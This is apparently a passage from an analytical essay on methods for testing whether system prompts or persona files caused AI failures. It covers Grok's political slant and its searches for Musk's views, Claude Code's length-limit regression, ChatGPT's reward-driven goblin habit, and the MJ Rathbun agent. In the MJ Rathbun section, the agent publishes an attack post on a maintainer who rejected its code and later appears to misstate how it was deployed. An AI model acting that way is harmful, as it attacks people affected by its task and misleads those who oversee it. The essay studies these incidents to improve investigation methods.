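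The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a more informative test of Grok's political slant. Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts from different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the 16 May prompt declined to answer without neutral statistics, while Grok with the 6 July prompt named the left. With the 11 July prompt, its answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, though it still leaned left on issues such as abortion.

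The newspaper compared whole prompts, so its results don't show the effect of any single line. They also concern ordinary political questions, and a prompt that shifts those answers may have little to do with praise for Hitler.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Grok 4 came out in the same week, and users could see its reasoning and searches. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The trace included a statement that Grok had no personal opinions. Grok then searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts on the subject. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel". Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025) quotes a trace in which another user found the sentence "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view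 is considered".

The searches are stronger evidence than the written reasoning around them. A trace may give a false reason for an action, but the software did run these queries and return their results, so readers can know that the model looked for Musk's opinion without trusting its account.

Grok's searches for Musk's views do not appear to come from an instruction to consult him. When Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, neither mentioned Musk. For controversial questions, the prompt's instruction was to use sources that represented "all parties/stakeholders". A model's copy of its own prompt may be incomplete, but xAI's comments also suggest that the prompt was not the cause. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that a developer, in a note in an updated prompt, described the behaviour as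 undesired and promised "a fix to the underlying model".

xAI published a fuller explanation on 15 July, which Willison (2025) quotes. When someone asks "What do you think?", the model reasons that an AI has no opinion. But it also knows that it is Grok 4 and that xAI built it, so it searches for what xAI or Musk has said in order to align itself with the company.

This explanation doesn't rule out an influence from the prompt. The prompt began with a persona line, "You are Grok 4 built by xAI", and xAI's account depends on the model knowing this. The line could have strongly influenced the searches even though it doesn't mention Musk. Read suggests that the word "stakeholders" may have contributed, because Grok seems to have counted Musk as one. He also suggests an explanation in which the prompt matters much less. Grok's training data must have contained a lot of writing comparing Grok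 to Musk, and the model may have learned from it to imitate Musk.

To help decide between these explanations, researchers could delete the identity line, the stakeholder line, or both, and count the searches for Musk in each case. Neither xAI nor Willison reports having done this.

When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok ignored the request for a one-word answer and wrote a long one with a table of arguments for each side. The Decoder adds that Grok also looked for Musk's views on abortion and the First Amendment, but didn't look for his views when someone asked about the best type of mango. These results fit xAI's explanation that the model looked for Musk's views when asked for its own political opinion.

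These are still single runs of a model whose behaviour varied. Willison knew of two other users who had seen the searches for Musk, and of one who asked the original question and saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead, then answer "Palestine". The opposite answers suggest that the search results affected the decision, but two runs could easily differ by chance. A proper test would keep the question and the reasoning fixed and change only the search results.

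xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt, which required answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If the searches then stopped, this would show that the new line could suppress the behaviour. It would not show that something in the old prompt had caused it, because a prompt can also override a habit that comes from training.

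The 8 July incident also affected Grok 4 through search results, an effect that no ablation of Grok 4's own prompt would have traced. According to xAI, the model had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the internet and found the meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The bot's earlier replies had thus become part of the model's input. xAI therefore told the model not to search when someone asks about its identity, and later added "even when asked" to the instruction.

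### Claude Code's length limit

From early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Less reasoning before answers |
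| Old reasoning deleted after an hour without activity | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Lower coding quality |

Anthropic wanted its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, to be less wordy, so it wrote an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It tested the instruction for several weeks, saw no decline on its chosen evaluations, and released it with the model.

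During the later investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran broader evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took the line out. This is the best-supported claim about a single instruction in the five cases, because Anthropic reports the exact text, the method and the size of the effect. Chance is also a less likely explanation because the drop was the same in both models.

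Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or runs, or say whether 3% means percentage points or a share of the original score. If the agent solved 60% of tasks without the line and 57% with it, reliably detecting the difference would take about 4,200 runs of each version. A test with a few hundred tasks could easily have missed the drop. The choice of tasks also matters, because a limit on words between tool calls might harm long jobs considerably and short ones not at all.

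The length limit may have caused the damage because the text between tool calls becomes input for the next step. Anthropic says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so a line that looks like a style rule could have removed text the model needed. Anthropic also attributes the damage to the limit "in combination with other prompt changes". If so, the 3% describes the line's effect in that prompt, and the line might have been harmless in an earlier one.

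The length limit was added six weeks after the complaints began, so it can't explain most of them. The other two faults had already ended by then. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one long, inconsistent decline. Someone who assumed a single cause would have rejected all three, because none fit all the dates. At first, Anthropic also had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in user feedback.

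Removing lines from the system prompt could not have revealed the two earlier faults, because neither was a line in the prompt. One involved the reasoning effort, a setting that the application sends with each request. The other was the deletion bug, which changed the conversation history. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning along with its edits and tool calls. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, every later request kept only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the reasoning from the current turn disappeared too.

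The agent then kept working with a record of its actions but not its reasons for them. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. A log of the system prompt would not have revealed the fault, because that text was unchanged, but a log of the assembled prompt would have shown what was missing. The fault also left the agent unable to reliably explain its own edits, even those it had made ten minutes earlier.

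Anthropic had difficulty reproducing the bug because its staff were running a slightly different version of the product. An internal experiment with message queues interfered, and a separate change to how the application displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. It took more than a week to confirm the cause. Rerunning a model with an edited prompt assumes that the rest of the input matches what users had, which wasn't true in this case. Anthropic has since committed to having more of its staff use the public version and to testing every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately.

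### ChatGPT's goblins

Deleting a persona prompt can also show that the prompt affects a behavior without showing where the behavior came from. Two thirds of ChatGPT's goblin mentions came from the few responses written with the Nerdy personality, so anyone who looked at the figures would have suspected its system prompt first. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI quotes call for "playful use of language" and enthusiasm for science, but they don't mention goblins or any other creature.

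OpenAI first looked into the habit in November 2025, when it found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more common. It identified the cause only after GPT-5.4, when staff compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained these words with outputs for the same task that didn't, and checked which training rewards gave higher scores to the outputs with the words. The reward for the Nerdy style stood out because it did so in 76.2% of the datasets.

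Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also began to mention goblins more often without the prompt. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could explain this. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often. Some of its answers then become examples for later fine-tuning, which may not preserve their link to the Nerdy prompt. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and more mentions than expected of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

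Some invented numbers show what a removal test would find. Suppose a model mentions goblins at these rates before and after training with the reward:

| | With the Nerdy prompt | Without it | Influence of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.9 points |
| After training | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.6 points |

An investigator who tests the trained model correctly finds that the prompt adds 3.6 points. The remaining 0.4% is the model's default, but that default is four times what it was before training, and the increase comes from a reward that existed only because of the persona. Editing the prompt cannot reveal this, since both versions of the test use the same trained weights. Detecting it requires comparing the model at different stages of training, as OpenAI did.

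Retiring the personality had the same limitation as a removal test. If former Nerdy users had then seen goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. OpenAI saw a drop with GPT-5.4, but mentions rose again with GPT-5.5, which had no Nerdy prompt.

OpenAI's evidence for the training explanation is strong but indirect. The preference for creature words appears on matched tasks, and their use rose in parallel with and without the prompt, as expected if the habit had spread. But outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured them for that. Retraining the model without the reward and counting the goblins would settle the question, but this is very expensive for a model of this size. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes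 may solve the problem, but because they were made together, the result won't show how much each contributed.

OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it added an instruction against goblins to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding agent. The company also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction. Users can therefore test how well the instruction suppresses the habit, but this ablation doesn't show where the habit came from.

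### MJ Rathbun's persona file

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected it. A post of about 1,100 words attacking him then appeared on the agent's blog. Shambaugh investigated the incident in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

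The only activity log came from GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code and hosted its blog. Shambaugh used GitHub's data to reconstruct a continuous 59-hour block of activity, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that block. The unbroken activity is good evidence that software was doing the work, but GitHub doesn't record what was in the agent's prompt or whether anyone sent it messages.

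The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and released its persona file, SOUL.md, which The Shamblog reproduces. In the file, the agent is a "scientific programming God", and its instructions include "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Others are to have strong opinions and to push back against humans or AIs who try to intimidate it. The operator claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication, and said most of their messages were five to ten words long.

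OpenClaw inserts SOUL.md automatically, so some version of the file was probably in the model's input. But the agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. The operator had also switched between several models from several providers, and the public record doesn't show which one wrote the attack.

Shambaugh gave his own odds on how the post came about:

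- He put 75% on the agent having acted autonomously. The posts came too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand, contained obvious invented facts, and differed in style from the operator's writing. The agent also apologised later and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a troll.
- He put 20% on the operator having ordered or approved the attack. The operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward, could have sent messages throughout, and might have invented the persona file.
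- He put 5% on a human having pretended to be an AI. Nobody had seen an attack like this before, and one study had estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, the social network for agents.

Within the 75%, Shambaugh distinguishes an operator who wrote a combative persona from an agent that drifted into one by editing its own file. The spelling mistakes in "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest a human author, while other lines read like AI text. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

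These odds concern who was responsible for the post. The probability that the persona caused it could be much lower. Suppose the persona could have mattered only if the agent acted autonomously, and that if the agent did, there was an even chance that the post depended on the persona. The overall probability would then be 0.75 × 0.5, or about 38%. The even chance is a guess, because nobody has published a test of the file.

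Shambaugh finds it easy to see how an agent with such "core truths" would write the attack. That reading is plausible, but the file also contained "Don't be an asshole", under the heading "The Only Real Rule", and "Charm over cruelty". If MJ Rathbun had accepted the rejection politely, a reader could have quoted those lines as the explanation. Readers also disagree about which lines mattered. Shambaugh names the ones about strong opinions, resourcefulness, calling things out and free speech, while another writer he quotes suspects the references to a god and free speech, and calls the configuration as a whole "very tame".

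Some of the most relevant instructions came from outside SOUL.md. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently about its work and to reflect on its experiences on GitHub. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The persona and the blogging instruction may both have been necessary for the post, as with the policy and its definition in the refund example.

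A test of the persona would go roughly as follows:

1. Rebuild the agent's input at the moment the rejection arrived, from the public GitHub thread, the released persona file and whatever the operator still has of its instructions and memory.
2. Connect the agent to a private copy of GitHub, so that nothing it writes becomes public.
3. Run it many times with the released SOUL.md, with OpenClaw's default file, and with the suspicious lines removed, both separately and together.
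4. Count how often it writes a personal attack, and repeat the whole procedure with each model the operator had used.

The default file is a useful comparison because it already includes an instruction to have opinions, and many OpenClaw agents run with it. If attacks were about as common with the default as with MJ Rathbun's version, the lines about a god and free speech would explain little. Attacks like this are probably rare, so the test might need many runs. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 0.5% rate, for example, takes about 860 runs of each version. If the agent's memory from that week is gone, the result would apply to a reconstruction that may differ from the real agent in important ways.

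The agent's own statements don't fill these gaps. In a later GitHub comment, it wrote that its operator had told it, but only after the incident, to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers. It also appeared to claim that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against relying on the comment.

### The cases compared

xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI each investigated their own product and published only a summary, so nobody outside can check the underlying runs. They also had reasons to prefer some explanations. A company may find it easier to blame a few outdated lines than the training of its model, although OpenAI did blame its training. All five cases became public because something had gone visibly wrong, which makes them a poor sample for estimating how often a system prompt or persona changes a decision.

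| Case | Record of the input | Comparison made | What it supports | Most useful missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's offensive replies | Eleven added lines, released afterwards | xAI removed lines and simulated the original threads again | The added lines probably contributed; the blame on three of them rests on xAI's word | Rates with and without each line, and with all three removed |
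| Grok 4 and Musk | Visible traces and searches; a prompt that the model printed | Users reworded the question, in a few single runs | The model looked for Musk's views without an instruction to do so | Reruns without the identity line, and with different search results |
| Claude Code | Exact wording of the length limit and dates of all three changes | Anthropic removed lines one at a time on a broad set of evaluations | The line lowered one score by 3%; it doesn't explain the earlier complaints | Number of runs, and results for combinations of lines |
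| ChatGPT's goblins | Part of the persona prompt, usage figures and training data | OpenAI compared rewards on matched tasks and tracked mentions through training | Training under the persona probably spread the habit beyond it | A model trained without the reward |
| MJ Rathbun | Persona file of uncertain date; GitHub activity only | None | The file is compatible with the attack | The model's identity, the file's history, and reruns with the default persona |
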